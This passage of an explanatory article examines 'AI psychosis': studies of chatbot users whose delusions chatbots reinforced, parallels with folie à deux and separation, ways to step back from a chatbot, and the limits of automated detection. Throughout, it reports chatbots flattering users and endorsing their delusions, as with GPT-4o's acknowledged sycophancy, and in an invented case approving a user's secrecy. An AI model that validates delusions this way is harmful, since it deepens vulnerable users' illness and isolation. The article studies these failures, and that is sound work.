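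The harm mostly began between April and September 2025 in the 86 reports that dated it. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT began drawing on past conversations. Morrin and colleagues point out that the growth in chatbot use could also explain the cluster. The reporting form could explain it too, because it began collecting reports that August, when people would have remembered recent troubles best.

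### What hospital records add

Hospital records include people who never contacted a support group. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 of these patients, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026.

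Lishchuk (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, an article on the Russian science site N + 1, reports that the researchers searched the records for words related to AI and kept the 73 patients who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. In 28 of them, chatbot use had made the symptoms worse. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

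The researchers also assigned the chatbot a role in each of the 28 cases of AI psychosis. In 18 (64%) it was an amplifier, worsening existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in three it was a catalyst, setting off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. Lishchuk reports that in the remaining case it was a co-author, developing a harmful story with the user, but Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog post, lists that case as unclassified. Either way, the chatbot mostly sustained or strengthened symptoms that had already begun.

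Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of the harmless users and 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use. A chatbot could amplify existing symptoms even in a first episode, because psychosis often develops over weeks or months before anyone seeks help. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people at this stage have confusing experiences and are "hungry for answers". A chatbot will give them an explanation at any hour, and that explanation may be delusional.

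The difference between the groups could also come from how doctors take notes. Lee points out that patients in a first episode may get a longer initial interview, so their doctors are more likely to hear about chatbot use. Some of the 28 patients with no recorded use may have used chatbots but never been asked about it.

The 0.013% is a share of mental health patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, so it does not measure the risk of using one. It is probably also too low, since the search could find chatbot use only where someone had written it down. Still, some psychiatrists who watched for such patients have seen few. John Torous, who works at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of them after reading the news, but Harvard (2026) reports that "the wave never came".

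Twenty-four of the 28 patients came for treatment after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers link this to the model's sycophancy. But more than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbots had far more users by then.

Neither study can show that a chatbot caused anyone's delusions. Morrin and colleagues relied on unverified accounts from people who already blamed a chatbot, and Bergson and colleagues judged the chatbot's role from medical records. Neither team followed similar people with and without chatbots over time. Coincidence is also a serious possibility. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and among that many people, a large number will have a first psychotic episode in a month when they happen to be using it.

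### Four rivals to induction

**Mania or early psychosis drives the heavy use.** Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause, and Sarma thinks excessive chatbot use may be a similar symptom. That could well be how the use begins. But a chatbot, unlike a shower, can tell a manic person that their plan to save Europe is brilliant, so heavy use may start as a symptom and then make the illness worse.

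**One rival explanation is that drugs or lost sleep cause the psychosis.** Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, describe a case of AI psychosis alongside substance-induced psychosis. Transcripts can mislead in such cases, because a chatbot may endorse every delusion of someone whom drugs would have made psychotic anyway. Unbound Medicine lists sleep deprivation and "unquestioning" use of the internet as factors that can make people more susceptible to a shared delusion.

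Sleep is the more complicated of the two, because the chatbot may be keeping the person awake. Morrin and colleagues counted 42 reports of intensive use, meaning use during most waking hours or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. If the lost sleep then brought on mania, the chatbot would have contributed to the illness without persuading the person of anything, so it would not be an inducer. Even a chatbot that contradicted every strange idea could contribute in this way.

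**Technology supplies only the content.** Caldwell and Ho note that delusions often reflect society's wider themes, and AI is now one of them. The best evidence for this explanation is the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. An equal number of patients had AI psychosis, so a delusion about AI is a poor sign that a chatbot helped produce it. Pronier made the same distinction between content and cause in his cocaine case.

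**The belief is mistaken but not delusional.** When a fluent source says that a new theory of physics is sound, someone who can't check it may believe it for ordinary reasons. Scientific or pseudoscientific discoveries featured in 16 of the 102 reports with delusions. The raters agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions (Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Morrin and colleagues think this may be because the short accounts did not always describe how firmly the person held the belief or whether they had tested it.

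The table gives observations that would help to decide between each rival and induction by the chatbot.

| Rival explanation | What would favour it | What would favour induction |
|---|---|---|
| Mania or early psychosis drives heavy use | Sleep, energy or suspicion changed before use increased | The person was sleeping and behaving normally until well after the chatbot began endorsing the belief |
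| Drugs or lost sleep | The delusion clears when the drug wears off or sleep returns, although the person is still chatting | The belief took hold while the person was sober and well rested |
| Technology supplies only the content | The person rarely used a chatbot, or it never endorsed the delusion; earlier delusions had other themes | Central claims of the delusion appear first in the chatbot's messages, and the person then adopts them |
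| Mistaken but not delusional | The person gives up the belief when a trusted source shows them good evidence | The person took the belief from the chatbot and keeps it despite evidence they would accept on any other subject |

None of these observations is decisive. A delusion may fade by itself in the week the person catches up on sleep, for example.

More than one explanation may also apply to the same person. Sarma suggests that some people would have had an episode anyway but that the chatbot made it worse or brought it forward. For them, early psychosis explains why the delusion began, and the chatbot may still partly explain why it lasted. If the person has been ill before, a doctor can roughly compare the episodes. If two earlier manic episodes lasted three weeks each, and one with heavy chatbot use lasted three months on the same treatment, the chatbot would be a plausible reason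 for the difference. This comparison isn't possible for someone in a first episode, which was the case for most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis.

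## Separating the person from the chatbot

If a chatbot is keeping a delusion going, the obvious remedy is to take the chatbot away. Psychiatrists have long applied this reasoning to human pairs, moving the secondary partner to another ward or household and waiting. If the delusion faded, they counted this as both a cure and confirmation that the dominant partner had imposed it.

### What a separation can test

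Among Gralnick's four types, only the imposed type should clear up with separation alone, because only in that type does the belief depend entirely on the inducer's company. *Folie à Deux: A Case of Husband and Children* (Sharma and Arora, 2021) recommends separation for the secondary in the imposed type, and medication for both partners in the simultaneous and induced types. It adds psychological treatment in the communicated type, because the secondary feels that giving up the delusion means rejecting the person who shares it.

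Separation tests only one of the three parts of the inducer's role, which is keeping the delusion going. Suppose a woman begins to suspect her neighbours, her husband agrees with her every evening, and she drops the suspicion within two weeks of going to stay with her sister. His agreement probably kept the belief going, but it started with her. A husband could also give his wife a suspicion that she keeps even when she is away from him. In the same way, whether a user recovers after giving up a chatbot does not show whether the chatbot started the delusion.

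### How well separation works in human pairs

*The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* has the largest set of treatment figures, covering 42 secondaries. Of these, 8 had separation only, 13 had separation with medication, and 26 had medication alone. These add up to 47, so the categories must overlap. Arnone and his co-authors write that doctors separated most of the pairs, but the two separation groups cover at most 21 secondaries, or half.

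The figures list treatments but not results, so they don't show whether the eight who had only separation did better or worse than the rest. Arnone and his co-authors nevertheless conclude that separation is not sufficient, because doctors medicated the secondaries about as often as the inducers. But prescribing rates don't show whether the secondaries needed medication, since a doctor with a frightened, deluded patient on the ward will seldom withhold an antipsychotic for weeks to find out.

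Two reviews compared results with and without separation, and their findings conflict. *Induced psychotic disorder*, which covers case reports published since 1974, found that physical separation gave better short-term results than leaving the pair together, particularly when the secondary was a child. *Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (Vigo, Ilzarbe and colleagues, 2018), which covers 48 patients under 18 from 30 families, found no such advantage. Of the 45 children with usable data, doctors had initially separated 18 from the adults involved, and those 18 fared no differently from the others.

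Neither result is strong. A comparison of 18 children with 27 is probably too small to detect a difference in recovery of less than about 40 percentage points. Doctors may also have separated the sickest children, which would hide a real benefit. There is even less evidence on long-term results, because case reports seldom mention them.

Newer reviews have not settled the matter. In *‘Come share my world’ of ‘madness’*, Menculini, Moretti and Tortorella (2020) found only nine papers that met their standards among 834 records, and described the outcomes of different treatments as conflicting. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* (2010) attributes the lack of knowledge about the best treatment to the difficulty of studying the condition in a controlled way.

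Individual cases at least show what a convincing separation looks like. Sharon (2018), in Medscape's *Shared Psychotic Disorder*, says that a secondary needs antipsychotics as well as separation, but also mentions a woman who improved quickly once she was apart from her husband. His delusions came from Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. She was not his blood relative and could not have caught the disease from him, so a shared illness is unlikely to explain her delusions.

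*Shared psychotic disorder – a case study of folie à famille* (Ivanovic Kovacevic, Sobot and colleagues, 2022) describes brothers of 16 and 17 whose mother had schizophrenia. Both believed that people had been recording and monitoring them since their father's death. After a few days in hospital, the older boy started an antipsychotic. His brother took only a low dose of anti-anxiety medication. Both recovered, which suggests that the younger boy did not need an antipsychotic, though he was less severely ill to begin with.

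*Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* (Shaikh and Lai, 2022) describes a rarer case, in which 62-year-old twins in New York were separated several times. Both sisters believed a "magic man" lived in their bodies and made them weak. On the latest admission, the secondary's delusion cleared by her second day on a separate unit. She started an antipsychotic that same day, so this episode alone is weak evidence that separation helped. But her earlier records also showed recovery soon after separation, and relatives had noticed that her delusions grew stronger near her sister and that she denied having any when they were apart. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation for several such recoveries than for one. Because the sisters lived together, each recovery was likely to be temporary.

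### When separation fails or does harm

Separation works less well when both partners have an illness of their own. Lew-Starowicz (2012), in *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions*, cites a study by Shiwach and Sobin in which most identical twins improved only briefly or not at all after separation. In the Geneva case, Schopfer and Eshmawey found that the mother, the inducer, lost her delusions within a few weeks, while her daughter only partly recovered. An imposed delusion should produce the opposite result. The daughter's doctors diagnosed severe depression with psychotic symptoms, which separation alone would not be expected to cure.

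Some separations fail because they are incomplete. Lew-Starowicz treated "Mr. D", a retired professor of 64 whose wife had convinced him that a mistress was drugging him at night and taking him away for sex, though he remembered none of it. On the ward he began to doubt the story, but his wife visited every day, and after each visit he was sure again. Within days she announced that the mistress had been seen in the hospital, and she later persuaded him to discharge himself. Lew-Starowicz thinks a longer separation would have helped. One moment of doubt is weak evidence that separation works, but drug treatment is unlikely to explain it, because his doctors had lowered his antipsychotic dose.

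Separation can also be dangerous. *Folie à deux: double case-report of shared delusions with a fatal outcome* (Talamo, Vento and colleagues, 2011) describes two sisters who attended treatment together for 20 months, until the dominant sister decided to continue treatment alone. She became increasingly anxious, impulsively took an overdose of her sister's medicines and died. The other sister needed several months in hospital before she did better in a community programme. This is one case, and both women had serious chronic illnesses, but it is a reason not to assume that only the secondary suffers when a close pair is separated.

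### Cutting contact, or changing what the partner says

In most human cases, doctors separated two people who shared a home. *Shared psychotic disorder in the digital age* (Banerjee, 2025) describes three young men in West Bengal for whom separation would have meant giving up only messages and voice calls. They belonged to the same online gaming group, talked every day, and had not met in person for more than two years. All three came to believe that a hidden organisation was watching them through their devices. The two secondaries relied on the oldest man for information and reassurance, and became distressed when they couldn't reach him.

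Banerjee restricted direct contact between the three and prescribed each of them an antipsychotic. Over the next two months or so, the secondaries improved more than the inducer. On a 30-item scale of psychotic symptoms, whose minimum score is 30, the inducer's score fell from 80 to 50, and the secondaries' scores fell from 86 to 44 and from 72 to 40. Measured from that minimum, the secondaries' scores fell by about three quarters and the inducer's by 60%.

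This is what one would expect if the inducer's messages had been sustaining the other two men's delusions, but the men took three different drugs, and two also had other kinds of therapy. Banerjee writes that the separation helped "even without use of antipsychotics", but all three men took them. A published reply, *Secondary psychotic syndromes should be excluded*, objects that doctors should first rule out other medical causes of psychosis.

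A different case bears more directly on chatbots, because the person who supported the delusion did not believe it. *Facilitation in Inducing Folie a Deux Through Healthy Precipitator*, a letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, describes "Mr. G", a 23-year-old who was convinced his brother-in-law was a Mafia leader planning to murder him. His sister had developed similar ideas first. Their mother thought the ideas were false, but an uncle had killed himself years earlier and she was afraid her daughter might too. So she supported her daughter unconditionally and even searched the house for surveillance equipment.

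Mr. G's symptoms began when he realised that his mother fully supported his sister's story. In hospital he got worse only after his mother's visits, and he tried to strangle himself after one of them. When the doctors explained this effect to his mother, she began to tell him plainly that the plot did not exist. He improved rapidly while still in contact with her, and was free of psychosis after six sessions of family therapy. He was also taking a sedative and having individual therapy, so the change in what his mother told him may not fully explain his recovery. If the letter's interpretation is right, an endorsement from someone who does not share the belief can sustain a delusion, and withdrawing the endorsement can help even while contact continues.

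### Six ways to step back from a chatbot

A user can separate from a chatbot by degrees. Some of the steps below reduce the chatbot's influence on the person, while others only make its earlier endorsements less likely to lead to more.

| Step | Chatbot's influence on the person | Chatbot's influence on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Stop altogether | Ends, unless the person rereads old conversations | Ends, because there are no new replies |
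| New conversation, memory on | Continues | Weaker, but stored memories may bring the belief back |
| New conversation, memory off | Continues, though the replies may be more sober | Ends, until the person brings the old material back |
| Ask another model | Continues, with a second opinion that may conflict with it | Absent from the second model's first answer; unchanged in the original conversation |
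| Time limit | Reduced, because there are fewer messages | Unchanged if the same conversation resumes |
| Another person present | Continues, but someone can contradict the chatbot | Unchanged |

Only the first step is separation in the psychiatric sense. Starting a new conversation with memory off is closer to what happened with Mr. G's mother, because the partner stays but its answers may change. This works only if the person also removes any standing instructions that set up a persona and doesn't begin by presenting the delusion as fact. Someone who misses the old replies can restore much of the context by pasting in a page of them.

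The same applies to a second opinion, which is worth more if the person describes the idea afresh, as Allan Brooks did with Gemini.

A daily time limit works best when each session also begins as a new conversation. A person who stops at midnight may sleep, talk to someone at breakfast and come back less certain. If they resume the same conversation, though, the chatbot still has the same context as the night before, so the break doesn't affect its next reply.

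Having another person present leaves both kinds of influence in place, so the result depends largely on how well the companion counters them. A sceptical relative who reads the replies as they arrive can point out that the chatbot has only repeated what the user wrote, but Brooks's best friend was soon caught up in the story himself.

*Induced psychotic disorder* argues, on theoretical grounds, that lasting recovery requires psychological separation as well as physical. For a chatbot user, this would mean no longer counting the chatbot's agreement as evidence. A man who deletes the app but still believes what it told him has separated from it only physically, and may well reinstall it.

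### What is known about people who stop

The evidence on whether it helps to stop using the chatbot comes mostly from individual accounts. None of the five cases judged earlier shows this clearly. Ms. A relapsed after going back to ChatGPT, but her medication and sleep had changed too, and Chail still reported Sarai's presence six weeks into custody. Support groups such as the Human Line Project hear from people who have given up a chatbot and from the families of people who haven't. These accounts can suggest what helped, but not how often stopping works, since someone who stopped and felt better within a week has little reason to join. Members also gain company from the group, which may itself help them recover.

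OpenAI has twice separated many people from a particular model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many users protested. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when OpenAI said about one user in a thousand was still choosing it each day. Some of those users described losing it as a bereavement and said the newer models were colder or felt like strangers.

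The distress of users who missed GPT-4o is evidence of attachment, not of delusion. People can grieve without being ill, and most of these users had presumably never believed anything delusional because of the chatbot. They had not lost access to chatbots either, since they could still talk to GPT-4o's successor in the same app. If the new model was less agreeable, the change may have helped users whose delusions GPT-4o had been endorsing. It may also have become part of their delusions, for example if they took it as proof that the company had silenced a conscious being. The death of the dominant sister in Talamo and colleagues' report is a reason for clinicians to ask about suicidal thoughts before and after someone gives up a chatbot they are deeply attached to.

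Break reminders are the mildest form of separation. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it is less likely to help someone who believes the fate of the world depends on the next message. Users can also dismiss the reminder and return to the same conversation.

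### Why recovery after stopping proves little

People with severe delusions often stop using a chatbot because they have gone into hospital. There they also get medication, regular sleep, meals and company, and lose access to alcohol and other drugs. Any of these may explain their recovery. Many episodes of mania or brief psychosis also end on their own, and people tend to enter hospital at the worst point of an episode, when some improvement is likely with or without treatment.

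Recovery may also cause someone to stop using the chatbot, because they lose interest in the secret mission they used to discuss with it. Relatives will remember that the improvement came around the time the chatting stopped, but may be unsure which came first.

Recovery after a patient stops using a chatbot is stronger evidence that the chatbot was sustaining the delusion if nothing else changed, as some invented figures show. Suppose a psychiatrist starts with a 50% belief that the chatbot was sustaining the delusion. On a ward, perhaps 80% of patients whose delusions a chatbot had sustained would recover within a month, compared with 60% of the others. A recovery should then raise the psychiatrist's confidence to only 57%. If the patient had stopped using the chatbot at home and changed nothing else, the recovery rates might be 60% and 20%, and a recovery would justify 75% confidence.

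Even when stopping use of the chatbot clearly caused the recovery, the person may have recovered because they were sleeping again, not because the chatbot was no longer endorsing their delusion.

### A comparison that would be better evidence

A better study would give every patient the same drugs and care and vary only the chatbot. Researchers could hardly let some patients keep using a chatbot they knew was endorsing a delusion, but they could assign whole wards at random. Staff on some wards would ask every new patient about chatbots and help heavy users stop, while staff on the others would continue their usual practice, which at present often means not asking. Each week, raters who did not know the patient's ward would assess how firmly the patient held the delusion.

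A second study could separate the effect of endorsement from that of lost sleep by asking half the patients to stop using chatbots entirely and letting the other half keep chatting in the daytime, with memory off and a model that does not endorse the delusion. If both groups recovered equally well, contact with a chatbot would not by itself impede recovery. Mr. G recovered while his mother was still visiting him, which suggests that this is possible.

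Such studies would need many hospitals. If the true recovery rates were 80% and 60%, researchers would need about 80 patients in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and more if they assigned wards instead of individuals. The Vanderbilt team found 28 suitable patients in more than three years of records.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 may offer an easier test. OpenAI chose the date, so nobody lost the model because they were getting better or worse, and users who did not pay never got it back. Researchers with dated chat logs could compare people who were discussing a delusion with GPT-4o that week with people who were doing so with another company's chatbot. If only the first group's messages became less delusional in the following weeks, the change of model would be a much more plausible cause than medication or sleep, which should have changed equally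 in both groups.

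## Detecting an escalating shared belief

Someone has to notice a shared belief before anyone can interrupt it, and in a household this is usually a relative or a doctor. When the belief develops in a chatbot conversation, software may be the only means of detecting it. That software has access to every message but to little other information about the person's life.

Strange beliefs are common, and most never become an illness. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinically significant delusions differed from other strange beliefs mainly in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed the person was. All three can grow over time, so one odd idea matters less than how the conversation changes around it.

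### Signs to look for across many turns

| Sign | How it may appear | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising certainty | "Could this be?" becomes "we know that"; objections start to count as proof | The person has learned more about the subject |
| A special mission | The idea acquires a task that only this user can carry out | Ambition or a religious vocation |
| Belief that the chatbot is conscious | The user tests its identity, worries that it is suffering or tries to free it | Philosophical curiosity |
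| Secrecy | The user decides to tell nobody, or the chatbot advises it | An unpublished invention, or an unsafe home |
| Withdrawal from people | Friends drop out of the conversation or appear only as people who don't understand | A bereavement or a move to a new city |
| Lost sleep | Messages continue through the night for several days | Shift work or a new baby |
| Plans to act | Letters to the authorities, a resignation, large purchases, a weapon | Most plans are harmless |
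| Growing endorsement by the chatbot | "Some people think" becomes "you have discovered" | The user asked for a story or a one-sided argument |

Some of these signs are easier to judge than others. Morrin and colleagues had clinicians code the 185 reports of harm and found that, among the features of the episode, the clinicians agreed most about lost sleep, with a kappa of 0.80. Kappa was 0.64 for belief in AI consciousness and 0.51 for a messianic or world-saving mission. Lost sleep takes less interpretation than a mission, for which a rater has to decide how grand an ambition must be. But only 16% of the reports mentioned lost sleep, and someone who doesn't mention it may still have been awake all night. The times of the messages are better evidence, unless the person works nights.

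A user's belief that the chatbot is conscious is, by itself, a weak sign of an escalating shared belief. All 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many healthy users do the same. Pierre and colleagues suggest two other red flags, immersion in the chatbot and deification of it.

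The person affected often has trouble noticing the change. Loss of insight, or not recognising that one is unwell, appeared in 41% of Morrin and colleagues' reports. Relatives and friends described it far more often than the affected people did, with a gap of 38 percentage points. Continued doubt isn't reassuring either, since Allan Brooks's belief escalated even though he repeatedly asked for a reality check.

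### Why no single message gives it away

In an invented case, a piano tuner asks a chatbot why a train horn and the bells of his local church sound the same chord. The chatbot explains how makers tune horns and adds that few people would have noticed. Over the next week he asks it to keep a list of other places where he hears the chord, and it begins to call the list "the pattern". At three o'clock one morning he asks whether somebody could have arranged it, and the chatbot replies that it can't rule that out. A few days later he mentions that his wife is tired of the subject, so he'll keep it between himself and the chatbot. The chatbot tells him he is wise to choose whom he trusts. He asks for help with a letter to the railway company. Finally he asks how much notice he must give at work and when the first train leaves for the depot.

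Read alone, the last message is a question about notice periods and train times. None of the earlier messages clearly treats an impossible idea as true, so a labeller using Mehta and colleagues' definition might flag none of them. The messages are much more worrying in sequence, because a question about a chord has become a secret and then, apparently, a reason to leave a job. Meanwhile, the chatbot has named the pattern, left open the possibility of a plot and approved of the secrecy.

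Even the whole sequence is inconclusive, because the tuner may be researching a radio play or may have been offered work at the depot. We would learn more by asking him what he expects to find there than by rereading the log.

### How automatic labelling works, and how well

In both studies of chat logs, a language model labelled the messages using a written definition of each behaviour, with examples that fit and examples that don't. For each message it returned a short explanation, supporting quotations and a score from 0 to 10. Moore and colleagues counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most behaviours, but raised the cutoff to 9 for those involving harm, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases.

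Mehta and colleagues measured the labeller's precision and recall against the majority view of three human raters. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are correctly flagged, and recall is the share of messages that should be flagged that the labeller finds.

| Messages | Precision | Recall | Agreement between human raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's | .75 | .82 | .60 |
| User's | .67 | .80 | .53 |

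According to the raters, a third of the user messages that the labeller flagged did not endorse a delusion, and it missed a fifth of the messages that did. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, much like the clinicians who coded Morrin and colleagues' written reports, so better software can't fully solve the problem.

The labeller's accuracy also varies by behaviour. Two members of Moore and colleagues' team checked every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. For chatbots misrepresenting their own abilities, the labeller agreed with human raters barely more than would be expected by chance (kappa 0.08). Across all 28 behaviours, precision was .66 in a sample of messages chosen because the labeller had flagged them, and .39 in messages drawn at random. The second figure is imprecise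 because it is based on only 49 flags. Moore and colleagues recommend using the labels only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

Precision would be lower still in ordinary conversations, where the behaviour is rarer. The labeller flagged 15.3% of the user messages in Mehta and colleagues' logs. If the precision and recall in the table hold throughout, it wrongly flags about 6% of harmless user messages. If one everyday message in 1,000 endorsed a delusion, about 99 in 100 flags would be wrong at the same error rates. The actual share of wrong flags would probably be lower, since most everyday messages are about things like recipes and spreadsheets, which are easy to rule out.

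Counting flags over a stretch of conversation should help. The same calculation suggests that the labeller wrongly flags about 10% of harmless chatbot messages. If these errors were independent, a stretch of ten harmless replies would get five or more false flags only about once in 600 times. Ten real endorsements in a row would almost always get at least five flags. But errors tend to cluster. A novelist who spends a month writing about a cult with a chatbot's help may set off false flags in every session.

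### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of how many users are affected. It estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives no newer rate. If the 2025 rate still holds among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, about 630,000 people show such possible signs each week.

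These are possible signs, not diagnoses, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. A detector that wrongly flagged seven in 10,000 healthy users would produce the 0.07% figure even if nobody were ill. The estimate also includes people whose chatbot never endorsed anything delusional, because it concerns the user's state.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the people who show signs (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly clears 99% of those who don't (its specificity). Both percentages are invented. Among a million weekly users, 700 show signs. The detector catches 560 of them and misses 140. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300, or 9,993 people. Therefore, only 560 of its 10,553 alarms are correct, or about 5%.

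| Specificity | Alarms per million users | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,553 | 560 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 1,559 | 560 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 660 | 560 | 85% |

Improving a detector's specificity raises the share of correct alarms far more than improving its sensitivity does. Even if a detector caught every real case, fewer than 7% of its alarms would be correct at 99% specificity.

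Human review doesn't easily solve the problem at this scale. With 900 million users, the first detector in the table would raise about 9.5 million alarms a week. Reviewing each for five minutes would take roughly 20,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

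### What an alarm can justify

When an alarm is right 5% of the time, the company flags about 18 people wrongly for every person it flags correctly. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if it does at least 18 times as much good in a real case as it does harm in a false one. Moving the conversation to a more cautious model, or leaving old memories out of its context, could meet this standard because a user who was only writing a novel loses little and the company can undo the change.

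Mehta and colleagues rule out using their labels for diagnosis, clinical triage, population screening or automated enforcement. Using the labels to suspend an account, call the police or tell a relative that the user seems psychotic would go against these limits. Mehta and colleagues also want any safety system built on such work to include human review and a way for people to contest its decisions.

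An explicit threat could lead to much greater harm, but reviewers can still find it hard to judge. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a ChatGPT user described gun violence over several days in June 2025. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some saw them as red flags. Management decided not to contact the police. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The decision looks wrong in hindsight, but many people who write about violence never commit any, and the reviewers had to decide without knowing whether this user would.

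OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure for self-harm. An adult user can nominate someone in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the situation, and if they also judge the concern serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no details of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour.

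A similar alert might suit people who have had a manic episode and want a friend to know if another begins. They would have consented while well, and because their risk is higher, more of the alerts would be correct. But a delusion can grow to include the contact. Stein-Erik Soelberg suspected his mother, and alerting her might have increased the danger.

### The model, a separate classifier or a clinician

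The model in the conversation can ask the user how they have been sleeping, which other software can't do. But a model deep in such a conversation is a poor judge of whether the conversation has gone wrong, because its judgement depends on the same context that may have led it to endorse the belief. Other companies' models did little better than ChatGPT when reporters tried them on Brooks's conversation.

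A separate classifier can assess a conversation without having to continue it, and can compare this week's messages with last month's. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time and a router for sensitive conversations. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators previously searched for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for psychological distress.

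OpenAI uses a written taxonomy of signs of psychosis and mania, and of milder signs such as isolated delusions, to train its models and measure their replies. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company also carries warnings from one conversation to the next. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

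The summaries would suit a belief that grows over weeks, but they currently cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Most of the other measures OpenAI describes outside the conversation are also limited to these risks. Trusted Contact is for self-harm, and *Our commitment to community safety* says OpenAI may revoke access when it detects someone planning violence. A user who is becoming certain of a cosmic mission but threatens nobody would mostly have to rely on the model's training and the router.

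Less is known about other companies. Moore and colleagues report that Anthropic has added restrictions to Claude to address mental health issues, and that Character.AI has ended open-ended role play for users under 18. Ending role play reduces the need to detect delusions among those users, though Character.AI still has to know who is under 18.

Companies could start by checking the chatbot's messages rather than assessing the user's state of mind. The labels are more accurate for chatbot messages than for user messages, and a company can correct its own product without deciding whether a customer is ill. OpenAI's own classifiers later detected the excessive validation in one of Brooks's conversations. This approach would miss delusions that keep growing even though the chatbot disagrees with them, but those aren't shared beliefs.

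A clinician can ask about sleep, speak to the family and test how the person responds to contrary evidence. Alarms are also much more reliable in a clinic. If one patient in ten on a ward had such a belief, about 90% of alarms from the detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct, compared with 5% among all users. But clinicians usually meet the person late, often after the belief has led to the loss of a job or a relationship.

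### Religion, fiction and sound ideas that look strange

Mehta and colleagues warn that religious, figurative, fictional and joking messages are especially easy to misclassify, and that errors may be more common for groups poorly represented among the raters. For example, a woman might write that God has called her to leave her job and serve the poor. If her faith explains the belief, it isn't a delusion, but the software has no information about her congregation. It would help to know whether people who share her faith recognise the calling, because they may not recognise a private revelation that she and a chatbot have worked out together.

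**Fiction and role play.** Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to help the labeller tell role play from sincere statements. Some conversations began as fiction and became sincere, so a story at the start of a log doesn't show that everything after it is role play. One user wrote stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet and eventually identified it with one of the mystical beings in the texts. A more useful sign of sincere belief is that the user has started asking a character for guidance on real decisions, such as whether to leave a marriage.

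**Unusual but sound ideas.** A nurse tells a chatbot that her hospital is hiding deaths, that managers are watching her, and that she has told nobody but plans to write to the regulator. Her messages show secrecy, suspicion and a plan to act, but she may be right. Labelling software can rate how implausible her claim sounds, but somebody has to check the records to find out whether it is true. Treating her as ill would harm her and might also protect the hospital.

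Privacy is a problem in every case, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. Mehta and colleagues say their statistical model needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, so analysts could track escalation without seeing the text. Software would still have to read the text to produce those labels. Mehta and colleagues also warn that someone could use similar methods to find vulnerable users and exploit them.

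Flagging users may harm them. Someone wrongly labelled delusional may feel ashamed or stop confiding in anyone. Users who know about the monitoring may turn to euphemisms or move to a service without it. For people with persecutory beliefs, a notice that their conversation had been flagged would be real evidence that they were being monitored.

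## Responding to the belief in conversation

Agreeing with a delusion may strengthen it, and attacking it may end the conversation. Clinicians have developed ways to respond without doing either. A chatbot can use much of their technique, although it can't watch the person's face or visit them the next day.

### How therapists talk about delusions

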